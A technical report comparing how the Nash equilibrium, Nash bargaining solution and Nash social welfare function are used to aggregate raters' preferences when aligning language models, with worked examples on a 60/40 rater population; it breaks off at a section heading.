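# Nash Equilibrium, Nash Bargaining and Nash Social Welfare in Aligning Language Models

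## Raters, policies and three ideas named after Nash

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour by asking people to compare its responses. These raters often disagree, so developers need a rule for turning their judgments into a single model. Researchers have borrowed three such rules from game theory and economics, all named after the mathematician John Nash: the Nash equilibrium, the Nash bargaining solution and the Nash social welfare function.

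A fairness theorem about Nash bargaining or Nash social welfare does not apply to a Nash equilibrium unless someone proves it there as well. Because the three ideas share a name, a reader who sees that developers trained a model to a "Nash" solution may credit the model with fairness results that economists proved for bargaining or social welfare, even if the developers computed an equilibrium. Two papers from 2026 both call their objective "Nash" but mean different things by it. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) approximate an equilibrium and prove a limit on how far any rival can beat their output in head-to-head comparisons. In *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026) maximize a product of users' utilities, which they choose because it penalizes inequality and guards each user against marginalization.

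### How ratings train a model

A rater is a person who reads a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. Developers use many such comparisons to adjust a model's policy, which is the probability of the model giving each possible response to a prompt. They start from a reference policy, which is the model's policy before preference training.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a single score. They then change the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the reference policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

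For the first step, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model to relate rewards to choices. It assumes that a rater prefers one response to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first response's reward minus the second's. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If 60% of raters prefer the first response, d is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41; if 90% do, it is about 2.2. Developers fit the model by choosing the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable.

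That 0.41 could describe raters who all waver, each choosing the first response six times in ten, or a population in which 60% firmly prefer the first response and 40% firmly prefer the second. The reward model does not distinguish the two cases, and its score need not match any rater's view. A developer who fits a reward model picks a voting rule for settling such disagreements, knowingly or not. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, the fitted rewards rank responses exactly by how often raters prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Many developers first replace each split among raters with the majority's choice, which changes the rule to counting how many majority contests each response wins.

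### Words for comparing responses and policies

The win rate of one response over another is the share of raters who prefer the first. The win rate of one policy over another is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers a response drawn from the first policy to one drawn from the second, counting identical responses as half a win.

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each other response. There may not be one. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each rater is perfectly consistent and the population goes round in a circle. No set of rewards can reproduce these majorities, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. (Ahmed and Ghasemi use the term differently. They give each user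 a separate Condorcet winner, which is simply the option that this user prefers to every other.)

Utility is a number for how good a response is for one rater or group. A policy's utility is the expected utility of its responses, so a policy that gives a response worth 1 with probability 0.3, and otherwise a response worth 0, has utility 0.3 for that rater. Utility differs from reward because a reward model gives each response a single score for everyone, while two raters can assign opposite utilities to the same response. A comparison records only the direction of a preference, so someone who finds B slightly worse than A and someone who finds B intolerable supply the same data point.

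An outcome is Pareto efficient if no alternative is better for someone and worse for no one. For a language model, this can be judged by raters' rankings of responses or by their expected utilities, and the results can differ. Suppose one rater values response A at 1, B at 0.4 and C at 0, while another values C at 1, B at 0.4 and A at 0. B is efficient by their rankings, because A is worse for the second rater and C is worse for the first. But always giving B is inefficient by their expected utilities, because a policy that tosses a fair coin between A and C gives each rater 0.5 instead of 0.4.

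Efficiency is a weak requirement, but RLHF can fail even the ranking version of it. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for reward models that compute scores as a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. For some populations, such a model scores one response above another even though every rater prefers the second. An efficient outcome can also be unfair. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter on comparing outcomes by people's utilities, Moulin points out that giving all the available resources to one person is typically efficient.

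### The three constructions

The equilibrium is that of the preference game, which *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) defines as a game in which two players each pick a policy and receive its win rate against the other player's policy. The input is a table of win rates, in practice the predictions of a model trained on raters' comparisons. The output is an equilibrium policy, one that no other policy beats.

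The players here are two copies of a model, and neither represents a group of raters or bargains on anyone's behalf. During training, Munos and colleagues pit the current policy against a blend of itself and the policy it started from. Hosseini and colleagues leave the model's parameters unchanged and play the same game when the model answers. They sample several candidate responses, estimate the win rate for every pair, and solve for the equilibrium among those candidates. In both cases, the raters supply the scoring but are not players.

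In a bargain the parties are the people themselves, or groups of them. The inputs are each party's utility for every feasible outcome and a disagreement point, the utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. The solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over that point. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gives the example of Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and their product, 60, is the largest any swap can give. RLHF researchers have adopted the definition, and *S2T-RLHF* (2026), a paper on stabilizing preference training, states it for any number of players.

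Nash social welfare is a score for outcomes and involves no players. An outside decision-maker multiplies the utilities of the raters or groups, or equivalently adds their logarithms, and chooses the policy with the highest score. The utilities are often weighted by group size. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but with one factor per half the products are 4 and 3, so the response that treats the halves alike scores higher. Moulin describes the rule as a compromise between adding up utilities and attending to whoever has least.

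The Nash bargaining solution and Nash social welfare both use products, and their formulas can look identical, but they measure utility from different zero points. The bargaining solution multiplies gains over a disagreement point, which is the outcome if negotiation fails. Social welfare multiplies utilities measured from a baseline that need not represent a failed negotiation. The Nash equilibrium uses neither a product nor individual utilities.

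Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) use two of the three ideas in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. Their "Nash" objective is the welfare product over labelled groups of raters, whereas Munos and colleagues use "Nash" for the equilibrium. For pairwise preferences that no reward can represent, Zhong, Gao and colleagues compute a policy of the same kind as the unregularized equilibrium and call it a von Neumann winner. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery.

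An example from Zhong and colleagues also shows why the inputs matter. Half the population values A at 1, B at 1/2 and C at 0, and the other half values C at 1, B at 1/2 and A at 0. Anyone who pools the comparisons finds that every response has a win rate of exactly one half against every other, so the pooled data cannot single out B as the compromise. Anyone who keeps the group labels and learns the two sets of utilities can see that B gives each half 1/2, while A or C leaves one half with nothing. (A coin toss between A and C also gives each half an expected 1/2, so B stands out only among single responses.)

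"Nash equilibrium" can also refer to games other than the preference game. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, study several language models that choose strategically which parts of the human population to align with. In their social-media setting, the models may ignore some groups altogether, apparently even at equilibrium, and the paper proposes a way to steer them out of that outcome.

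### How one name came to cover all three

The equilibrium in the preference game is older than Nash's work. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved the minimax theorem for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, if both players may randomize, the highest expected payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the second player can hold the first. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, recounts that von Neumann set out to treat games with any number of players but could prove the existence of optimal strategies only for two-player games.

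The preference game needs only two players. Their win rates always add up to 1, so subtracting one half from each makes it a zero-sum game, the kind von Neumann studied. Munos and colleagues cite his 1928 theorem, and no later result by Nash, to explain why a solution of their unregularized game is an equilibrium.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, went beyond that case. The note, about a page long, defines an equilibrium for any finite number of players and any payoffs as a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. It proves that an equilibrium always exists and adds that, for two-person zero-sum games, its existence is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem. The note does not discuss fairness. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, a retrospective on the note, discuss the prisoner's dilemma, in which the equilibrium leaves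 both players worse off than cooperation would. That cannot happen to the two players of the preference game, because one player's win rate can rise only if the other's falls. This guarantee does not extend to the raters, because they are not players in the game.

The bargaining paper appeared three months later, in April 1950, and in it Nash describes the solution as representing what the two parties might accept as "fair bargains". Nash himself connected bargaining to equilibrium in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), where he derived a cooperative solution in two ways, once from axioms and once from a model of negotiation in which the parties play a non-cooperative game. Holt and Roth trace the Nash program, the attempt to explain cooperative agreements as equilibria, to this work. This link between equilibrium and bargaining requires the bargaining parties to be the players in the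 game, which is not the case when two copies of a language model compete for win rate.

The welfare function came last, in *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979). Nakamura and Kaneko assumed that one alternative, the "origin", is among the worst states for every member of a society, and proved that only the function they named after Nash meets their list of criteria for social choice. Recent machine-learning papers cite this history. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026), for example, credits Nash with the bargaining solution and the 1979 paper with the uniqueness result for the welfare function.

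### A population for the worked examples

A small example is enough to compare all three ideas. It has one prompt and two responses, A and B. Sixty percent of the raters value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. Each rater always picks the response they value more.

A therefore has a win rate of 60% over B and is the Condorcet winner. A policy is a number p, the probability of giving A. Its utility is p for each rater in the majority and 1 − p for each rater in the minority. Every p from 0 to 1 is Pareto efficient by expected utilities, because any change in p raises one group's utility and lowers the other's. Efficiency doesn't rule out any policy, so any difference between the answers must come from how each construction treats the two groups.

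The utilities of 1 and 0 are assumptions that comparisons cannot confirm. If the minority cared ten times as much about getting B, the raters would make the same choices and the win rate would still be 60%. The preference game requires only that win rate. The bargaining solution requires the utilities and a disagreement point, which the description of the population does not specify, so someone has to choose one. The welfare product requires the utilities and a decision about whether to count them by rater or by group. It can have one factor for each rater, so that the larger group contributes more factors, or one for each group regardless of size.

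## Computing the equilibrium of the preference game

Nash learning from human feedback starts from a table of win rates between responses. Munos and colleagues estimate the win rates with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the first response. They suggest building this model by prompting a language model to pick the better of two responses, then training it further on raters' recorded choices.

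With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the output would equal the true share of raters, no matter which policy had written the responses. A reward model lacks this property. It scores each response relative to the others in its training data, so a different mix of responses can change the score. (With limited data, a preference model also depends on which responses raters compared, though Munos and colleagues expect it to depend on them less.)

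Write P(y ≻ y′) for the share of raters who prefer response y to response y′, with P(y ≻ y) set to 1/2. The win rate of policy π over policy π′ is then:

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≻ y′)

If there are many prompts, the win rate averages over those too. The target is the policy

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ].

A policy π's worst win rate is its win rate against the rival that does best against it. The equilibrium policy is the one whose worst win rate is highest.

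In the 60/40 population, if one policy gives A with probability p and its rival gives A with probability q, the first policy's win rate is 1/2 + 0.1(p − q). The rival does best by setting q = 1, whatever p is. The first policy's win rate is then 0.4 + 0.1p, which is highest at p = 1. The equilibrium policy therefore always gives A, so each rater in the majority gets utility 1 and each rater in the minority gets 0.

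### Why the equilibrium wins at least half its comparisons

The preference game is constant-sum because the two players' win rates add up to 1. It is also symmetric, since both players choose from the same policies and swapping policies swaps their payoffs. The value of the game, meaning the win rate each player can guarantee, is therefore 1/2.

Let v be the highest win rate the first player can guarantee. By symmetry, the second player can also guarantee v, which limits the first player to 1 − v. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, these two values are equal, so v is one half. An equilibrium policy therefore wins at least half its comparisons against any policy. No policy can guarantee more, because every policy wins exactly half its comparisons against itself.

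Voting theorists studied this solution, which they call a maximal lottery, long before anyone used it to train a language model. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) traces it to Kreweras (1965) and to Fishburn (1984), who studied it in more detail. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options whose expected majority margin against every other distribution is at least zero. The majority margin is the share of voters who prefer one option minus the share who prefer the other. With no ties, it equals twice the win rate minus 1, and this rescaling does not change which strategies are optimal.

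Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, arrived at the maximal lottery from machine learning and named it the von Neumann winner. They were studying systems, such as search engines, that learn from users' choices between two results. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that the objective of Nash learning yields a maximal lottery if raters who are indifferent between two responses pick one at random.

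### What the equilibrium does with a majority

If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy gives it with probability 1. If a policy sometimes gives another response, a rival that always gives the Condorcet winner ties when both give it and wins a majority the rest of the time. The rival's overall win rate is then above one half, so the policy can't be an equilibrium.

The equilibrium policy gives the majority's response every time, whether the population is split 51/49 or 95/5. At exactly 50/50, every policy is an equilibrium. Brandl and colleagues contrast the equilibrium with random dictatorship, which picks one voter at random and adopts that voter's favourite, so it would give A with probability 0.6 on the 60/40 population. They describe the two rules as opposite extremes among reasonable ways of choosing between two options, one following the majority and the other dividing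 the probability in proportion to support.

Randomizing is necessary only when there is no Condorcet winner. In the three-way cycle described earlier, each response has an equilibrium probability of one third. When the majorities in such a cycle differ in size, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The equilibrium probabilities are then 29% for A, 14% for B and 57% for C. They depend on the head-to-head margins, not on how many raters like each response best.

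Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using 2,048 simulated colour comparisons per experiment. In one population, three raters in five preferred blue to red to green, and the other two preferred red to green to blue. Blue is the Condorcet winner, but red wins more pairwise comparisons overall (7 against 6). Standard RLHF trained the model to answer red almost always, while a self-play method that approximates the equilibrium trained it to answer blue almost always. When the researchers removed green, 60% of raters preferred blue to red, and both methods produced blue. The equilibrium and reward-based training can therefore favour different responses, but on the two-response population in this report's example they select the same one, and neither gives the minority a share.

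Two further properties hold whatever the majority preferences are. The equilibrium gives probability zero to any response that every rater ranks below the same alternative, so it is Pareto efficient with respect to the raters' rankings, which some reward models are not. Adding exact copies of a response also leaves the equilibrium unchanged, whereas copies can change the Borda winner, as Dudík and colleagues point out.

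### Adding a penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers rarely solve the game in this pure form. As in RLHF, they add a KL penalty, either because the preference model is more accurate on responses like the reference policy's or because they know the reference to be safe. In the version of Munos and colleagues, the first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, reference) + τ KL(π′, reference),

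where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Each player pays for its own distance from the reference. The modified game has exactly one equilibrium, even where the original has many, and its value is still one half.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, write this equilibrium as the solution of an equation. The probability of each response y is proportional to

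reference(y) × exp( P(y ≻ π*) / τ ).

So the policy starts from the reference and shifts probability towards responses with high win rates, more so when τ is smaller. The equation is usually hard to solve because π* appears on both sides, but it is easy in the 60/40 population, where A's win rate exceeds B's by 0.1 against any policy. The policy's odds of A to B are therefore the reference's odds multiplied by exp(0.1/τ).

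| Penalty τ | Probability of A if the reference gives A 50% of the time | If the reference gives A 20% | If the reference gives A 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 22% | 91% |
| 0.247 | 60% | 27% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 40% | 96% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a 50/50 reference policy and τ = 0.1, a majority rater has utility 0.73 and a minority rater 0.27. The minority gets more than in the pure equilibrium, but the gain comes from the reference policy and the penalty. If the reference policy gave A 90% of the time, the same 40% of raters would each have utility 0.04.

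The policy matches the population's 60/40 split only when the reference is even and τ is near 0.247. With the same settings, it nearly matches a 70/30 population, giving A 69% of the time, but in a 90/10 population it gives the minority's response 16.5% of the time instead of 10%. A developer who already knew the split could tune τ to reproduce it, but the method does not call for this.

The penalty also weakens the guarantee against rivals. The policy that gives A 73% of the time loses to a policy that always gives A, which wins 52.7% of comparisons. The guarantee still holds against rivals that are at least as close to the reference, because such a rival's penalty is no larger, so the rival cannot win more than half the comparisons.

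### Training by self-play

When only a handful of responses are possible, a standard linear program finds the unpenalized equilibrium. A language model can produce far too many responses for that, so developers approximate the equilibrium by self-play. For each prompt, the current policy produces one response and an opponent, which is some version of the same model, produces another. The preference model estimates the chance that a rater prefers the first response, and training makes that response more likely if the estimate minus the penalty is high.

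A common problem with such methods is that the policy circles the equilibrium without settling. Older algorithms guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches it, and storing every past version of a large model is impractical. With the blended opponent that Munos and colleagues use, the latest policy itself converges. They prove that after T updates the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). At τ = 0.1 the bound is 800/(T + 1), and at τ = 0.01 it is 80,000/(T + 1), so a weak penalty can make training much slower. The proof assumes exact win rates and a policy that can adjust the probability of each response independently, which language models cannot do.

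Their text summarization experiment used another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The best blend beat an RLHF baseline in 60% of comparisons, while a model trained only against the fixed starting model beat it in just 15%. Munos and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to show that one approach is superior.

Later work has tried to speed up convergence and remove the penalty. Zhou and colleagues take a trial step, measure win rates there, and use them to take the real step from the starting point. In theory, each update then shrinks the distance to the penalized equilibrium by a constant factor. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, drop the penalty because it biases the result away from the original equilibrium. They prove similarly fast convergence after an initial phase, provided some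 equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. Any population with a Condorcet winner, including the 60/40 population, fails that condition.

These results mostly take the win rates as known, but in practice developers must choose which responses to pay raters to compare. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that standard self-play can fail here. If the reference policy almost never produces a good response, raters almost never compare it with anything. They construct a case in which the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as e^(1/(4τ)), which is about 12 at τ = 0.1 and about 72 billion at τ = 0.01. To address this, they train a second policy that looks for opponents in poorly explored parts of the game. A practical version outperformed the RLHF and Nash-learning methods they compared it with when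 they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, observe that the main algorithms all aim at the same penalized equilibrium and consider only expected win rates. As in the earlier example of pooled comparisons, expected win rates can fail to separate a compromise from a divisive response, and faster convergence to the usual equilibrium would not fix this. They propose a different game in which players also care about the spread of outcomes, including the worst ones.

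### What the distortion theorem guarantees

The guarantees so far are about winning comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much utility the equilibrium delivers. It measures a method by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average utility, and a distortion of 4 means that in some population it delivers a quarter of that.

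Their theorem depends on a model of how raters choose. Every rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This is a separate Bradley–Terry model for each rater, with no assumption that raters share the same utilities. The temperature parameter β says how reliably raters pick what they value more. At β = 5, a rater picks the better response 99% of the time if the utilities differ by 1, but only 62% of the time if they differ by 0.1. (Notation varies: Zhou and colleagues and Nan and colleagues use β for the KL penalty, which is τ here.)

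With enough comparisons, the equilibrium has a distortion of at most

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. At β = 5 it is 2.53, so the equilibrium delivers at least 39% of the best possible average utility. At β = 10 the figure is 20%.

The proof uses the slope of the curve σ, which is steepest at zero, where it equals 1/4, and flattens as the gap in utilities grows. Let ℓ be the average slope between 0 and β, which is (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. Gölz and colleagues show that one response's win rate over another, minus one half, is at most β times (1/4 × the first response's average utility − ℓ × the second's). The same bound holds for policies. Take the equilibrium as the first policy and the policy with the highest average utility as the second. The equilibrium wins at least half of these comparisons, so the expression in brackets cannot be negative. The ratio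 of the best average utility to the equilibrium's is therefore at most (1/4)/ℓ, which is the formula above.

No method can do better if each rater supplies only one comparison. Take β = 5 and suppose about 2.5% of raters value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The first group almost always chooses the special response, and the second chooses against it slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every win rate is exactly one half. The special response has 2.53 times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the data identifies it. If each rater supplies several comparisons, a method might use patterns within one rater's choices. Even then, the limit applies to any rule, including the equilibrium, that gives a response no more than an equal share of the probability if it loses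 to every other response.

Reward-based training does worse on this measure. Without a KL limit on how far the policy may move from the reference, its distortion is at least about β for large β, roughly double the equilibrium's, and at most the square of the equilibrium's bound. With that limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in β.

In the bad case, there are three responses, a, b and c. A large majority values c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0, while a tiny minority values only b. Most of the training comparisons involve c, but the reference policy almost never produces c, so in effect the new policy must choose between a and b. Response a is better on average. But in the training data, a and b are nearly always compared with c and nearly always lose, and b wins slightly more often because of the minority, so the reward model scores b above a. The equilibrium avoids this error because it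 uses the direct comparison between a and b, which a wins about 73% of the time.

That construction relies on raters comparing responses very different from those the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly reward-based training can do when the compared responses match the reference policy's. The equilibrium's bound holds for any reference policy and any choice of pairs. It also holds with the KL penalty, if the equilibrium is measured against the best policy that stays at least as close to the reference as the equilibrium does.

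All these bounds concern average utility, which can be at its highest while a minority gets nothing. In the 60/40 population, if everyone values their preferred response at 1 and the other at 0, always giving A yields the highest possible average, 0.6. If the majority instead valued A at only 0.1 and raters still always chose what they valued more, the equilibrium would still be A, with an average of 0.06, whereas always giving B would yield 0.4. The theorem does not rule this out, because perfectly reliable choices correspond to an infinite β, where the bound is also infinite.

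With β = 5, the lukewarm majority would choose A only 62% of the time, while the minority would almost always choose B. A's win rate would fall to 38%, and the equilibrium would switch to always giving B. Because raters' choices are noisy, the win rate now reflects how strongly they feel. The average rises to 0.4, again the highest possible, but the 60% who prefer A now get nothing.

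## Computing the Nash bargaining solution

In the 60/40 population, the equilibrium of the preference game gives the majority everything. The Nash bargaining solution guarantees each party at least what it would get without an agreement.

### The problem and its four axioms

Nash considered two people who can both gain by cooperating. He represented each feasible outcome as a point whose coordinates are the two people's expected utilities. He assumed that the set of these points is bounded, includes its boundary and is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Lotteries make the set convex, since a fair coin toss between two outcomes gives the midpoint. A language model's policy is already a lottery over responses, so the convexity assumption suits it well.

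One feasible point is the disagreement point, (d₁, d₂). The solution is the feasible point that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

among those that give each party at least its disagreement utility. With more parties, there is one factor for each.

Nash did not start from the product. He proved that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, now known as his axioms:

1. Pareto efficiency, judged by expected utilities. The parties never settle on an outcome if another feasible outcome is better for both.
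2. Symmetry. If swapping the two parties would leave the bargaining problem unchanged, they gain equally.
3. Scale invariance. Multiplying all of one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change which outcome the parties choose.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. Removing outcomes that the parties would not have chosen does not change their choice.

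To prove this, we measure utilities from the disagreement point, which becomes (0, 0), and rescale each party's utility so that the feasible point with the largest product of utilities becomes (1, 1). Scale invariance allows both steps. No feasible point can now have utilities that add up to more than 2. If (0, 2.5) were feasible, for example, every point between it and (1, 1) would be too, including (0.9, 1.15), where the product is 1.035 and exceeds the maximum of 1.

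All the feasible points therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If the whole square were feasible, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). Restricting the square to the feasible points removes only outcomes other than (1, 1), so by the fourth axiom the solution is still (1, 1).

Because the solution is scale invariant, a developer doesn't have to compare how strongly different people feel. If the minority in the 60/40 population cared ten times as much about getting B, its factor in the product would be ten times larger for every policy, so the same policy would still maximize the product. This also means that the solution doesn't give a party more because it has more at stake.

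The fourth axiom is easier to dispute. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares Nash's rule with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which equalizes the parties' gains as fractions of the most each could obtain. Suppose two equal parties, the majority and the minority, start from (0, 0), and a developer forbids any policy that gives A more than 60% of the time. Nash's rule gives A half the time with or without the ban. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the ban cuts A's probability from 50% to 37.5%, because the majority's best possible result falls from 1 to 0.6. Someone who thinks lost opportunities should weaken a party's claim will prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

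### What the solution promises

The solution guarantees two kinds of fairness: no party ends up below its disagreement utility, and parties in symmetric positions gain equally. The first guarantee applies to a party's expected utility, so a rater whose tastes differ from the rest of the party can still lose, and the party may dislike some individual responses.

Equal gains need not produce equal results. The rule divides only what the parties gain by agreeing, so a party that starts worse off keeps its disadvantage. Nash's symmetry axiom expresses equal bargaining skill, and a party of a thousand raters counts the same as a party of ten unless someone adds weights.

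Nash also assumed that the two people are highly rational and know each other's tastes. Raters who compare responses for a developer don't negotiate, so the developer acts more like an arbitrator and decides whether to treat the parties as equally skilled. This is a modelling and normative choice, as Zhong and colleagues say of giving every party equal weight in their welfare product.

### Solving the 60/40 population

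If the majority is one party and the minority is another, their utilities, p and 1 − p, add up to 1. They can therefore gain a total of 1 − d₁ − d₂ by agreeing, and they split this gain evenly if they have equal bargaining power.

Suppose first that disagreement means no answer, which is worth 0 to everyone. The product of the two parties' gains is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Each party gets 0.5, even though one has 60% of the raters.

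Now suppose that disagreement means keeping a reference policy that gives A half the time, B a tenth of the time and a useless answer otherwise. The disagreement point is (0.5, 0.1), and the product is (p − 0.5)(0.9 − p), which is largest at p = 0.7, so the solution is (0.7, 0.3). Each party gains 0.2 because useful answers replace the useless ones. The minority's utility triples, but the gap between the parties remains 0.4.

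If the reference policy instead gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, the disagreement point is (0.8, 0.2). This policy gives no useless answers that could be replaced, so any change that helps one party hurts the other. Nash excluded this case by considering only problems in which both parties could gain. The natural extension is to stay at (0.8, 0.2), the only feasible point at which neither party loses. A developer could then truthfully say that the reference policy is already the Nash bargaining solution, but this would not be evidence that it treats the minority fairly.

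Bargaining leaves no party with less utility than it has under the reference policy, but the KL penalty in the preference game does not guarantee this. When the reference policy split evenly between A and B, the penalized equilibrium at τ = 0.1 cut the minority's utility from 0.5 to 0.27. Bargaining from the same reference would leave it at 0.5.

### Choosing the parties and the scope of the bargain

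Zhong and colleagues describe a party as either a single person or a stakeholder group represented by several raters, and they leave the choice of parties to others. That choice can matter as much as the raters' preferences.

Suppose the developer splits the majority into two parties with the same tastes, perhaps by age. With disagreement utilities of zero, the product becomes p × p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 2/3. Each majority member now gets a utility of 2/3 and each minority member gets 1/3, instead of 1/2 each, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Splitting the minority instead would give the majority 1/3 and the minority 2/3, and with one party per rater the solution would be (0.6, 0.4).

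Weights can remove this effect. Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, notes that dropping the symmetry axiom allows weighted versions of the product, in which each gain has an exponent. With exponents of 0.6 for the majority and 0.4 for the minority, the solution from (0, 0) is (0.6, 0.4). Dividing the majority into two parties with exponents of 0.3 each doesn't change the solution, because the product of their factors equals the original factor.

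| Disagreement point | Two equal parties | Majority split into two parties | Two parties weighted 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.60, 0.40) |
| (0.5, 0.1) | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.77, 0.23) | (0.74, 0.26) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.80, 0.20) |

Each pair lists a majority rater's utility first and a minority rater's second. The weights affect only how the gains over the disagreement point are divided, so weights that match the population shares do not make the final utilities proportional to those shares unless the disagreement point allows it.

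The developer must also decide whether the parties bargain over each prompt separately or over all prompts together. Suppose the majority party gets 0.9 from its preferred response to one prompt and the minority party gets only 0.1 from its own, while on a second prompt the stakes are reversed. With a disagreement point of zero, bargaining separately results in a fair coin toss between the two responses on each prompt, and each party's expected utilities add up to 0.5. A joint bargain gives each party its way on the prompt it cares about more, so each gets 0.9. Bill and Jack gain from their swap in the same way. The joint bargain is better for both parties overall, but it guarantees only their totals, and the minority gets nothing on the first prompt.

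### Choosing what disagreement means

Even a seemingly neutral starting point like "no answer" requires knowing how each party values it. So far, the minority has valued A and no answer equally, at 0. Suppose instead that it prefers no answer to A and values A at −1. Its utility is then 1 − 2p, and the product p(1 − 2p) is largest at p = 0.25, so the majority's response, A, appears half as often as before. If the minority values A at −9, A appears only 5% of the time.

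A party can't gain by multiplying all its utilities by ten, but it can gain by exaggerating how much worse the other side's response is than no agreement. Comparisons between A and B can't reveal this, because a minority rater picks B whether or not they exaggerate. The developer would need comparisons in which giving no answer is one of the options.

The reference policy is easier to work with because developers can sample from it and estimate how much each party would gain over it. Fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each party's comparisons leaves an unknown constant in that party's rewards, but the constant cancels when developers subtract the reference policy's expected reward. Without a disagreement point, the constant remains in the welfare product, and Zhong and colleagues note that it can change which policy maximizes the product. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) takes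 a similar approach to fairness in prediction, treating groups as the bargaining parties and their results under a baseline predictor as the disagreement point.

The baseline is hard to justify. A reference policy reflects its training data and its developers' earlier choices, and groups that those choices served badly start from a low baseline. This policy may also not be what would happen without an agreement, since a developer might release another model or none. Vartiainen makes the related complaint that solutions in the arbitration literature typically depend on the disagreement point, yet researchers rarely explain why that point should take effect if the parties fail to agree.

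Vartiainen gives the example of two roommates who share the only available apartment in town. If they can't agree on rules about cleaning and music, they still have to live together, but the problem doesn't specify how. People who share a language model are in a similar position.

Vartiainen lets the set of feasible utilities determine the disagreement point. His rule selects the feasible solution s and feasible reference point r that maximize (s₁ − r₁)(s₂ − r₂), where s must be at least as good as r for both parties. He proves that, for two parties, only this rule satisfies versions of Nash's four axioms that apply to the solution and the reference point together.

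The rule needs at least one feasible outcome that is better for both parties than another. The 60/40 population has no such pair of outcomes if A and B are the only responses. If we add a useless answer worth 0 to both parties, the rule gives (0, 0) as the reference point and (0.5, 0.5) as the solution.

The result still depends on someone's judgment about which bad outcomes count as feasible. For example, a fourth response might be worth 0 to the majority and −1 to the minority. Nobody would choose it, and adding it would not change the solution if the disagreement point were fixed at (0, 0). But under Vartiainen's rule, it becomes the reference point and the solution moves to (1, 0), so the policy always gives A. The minority's gain is now measured from −1, so a payoff of 0 counts as an improvement. A language model can produce almost any text, including text that is terrible for one group,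 so a developer who used this rule would have to decide which responses to exclude.

### Bargaining between groups in language-model training

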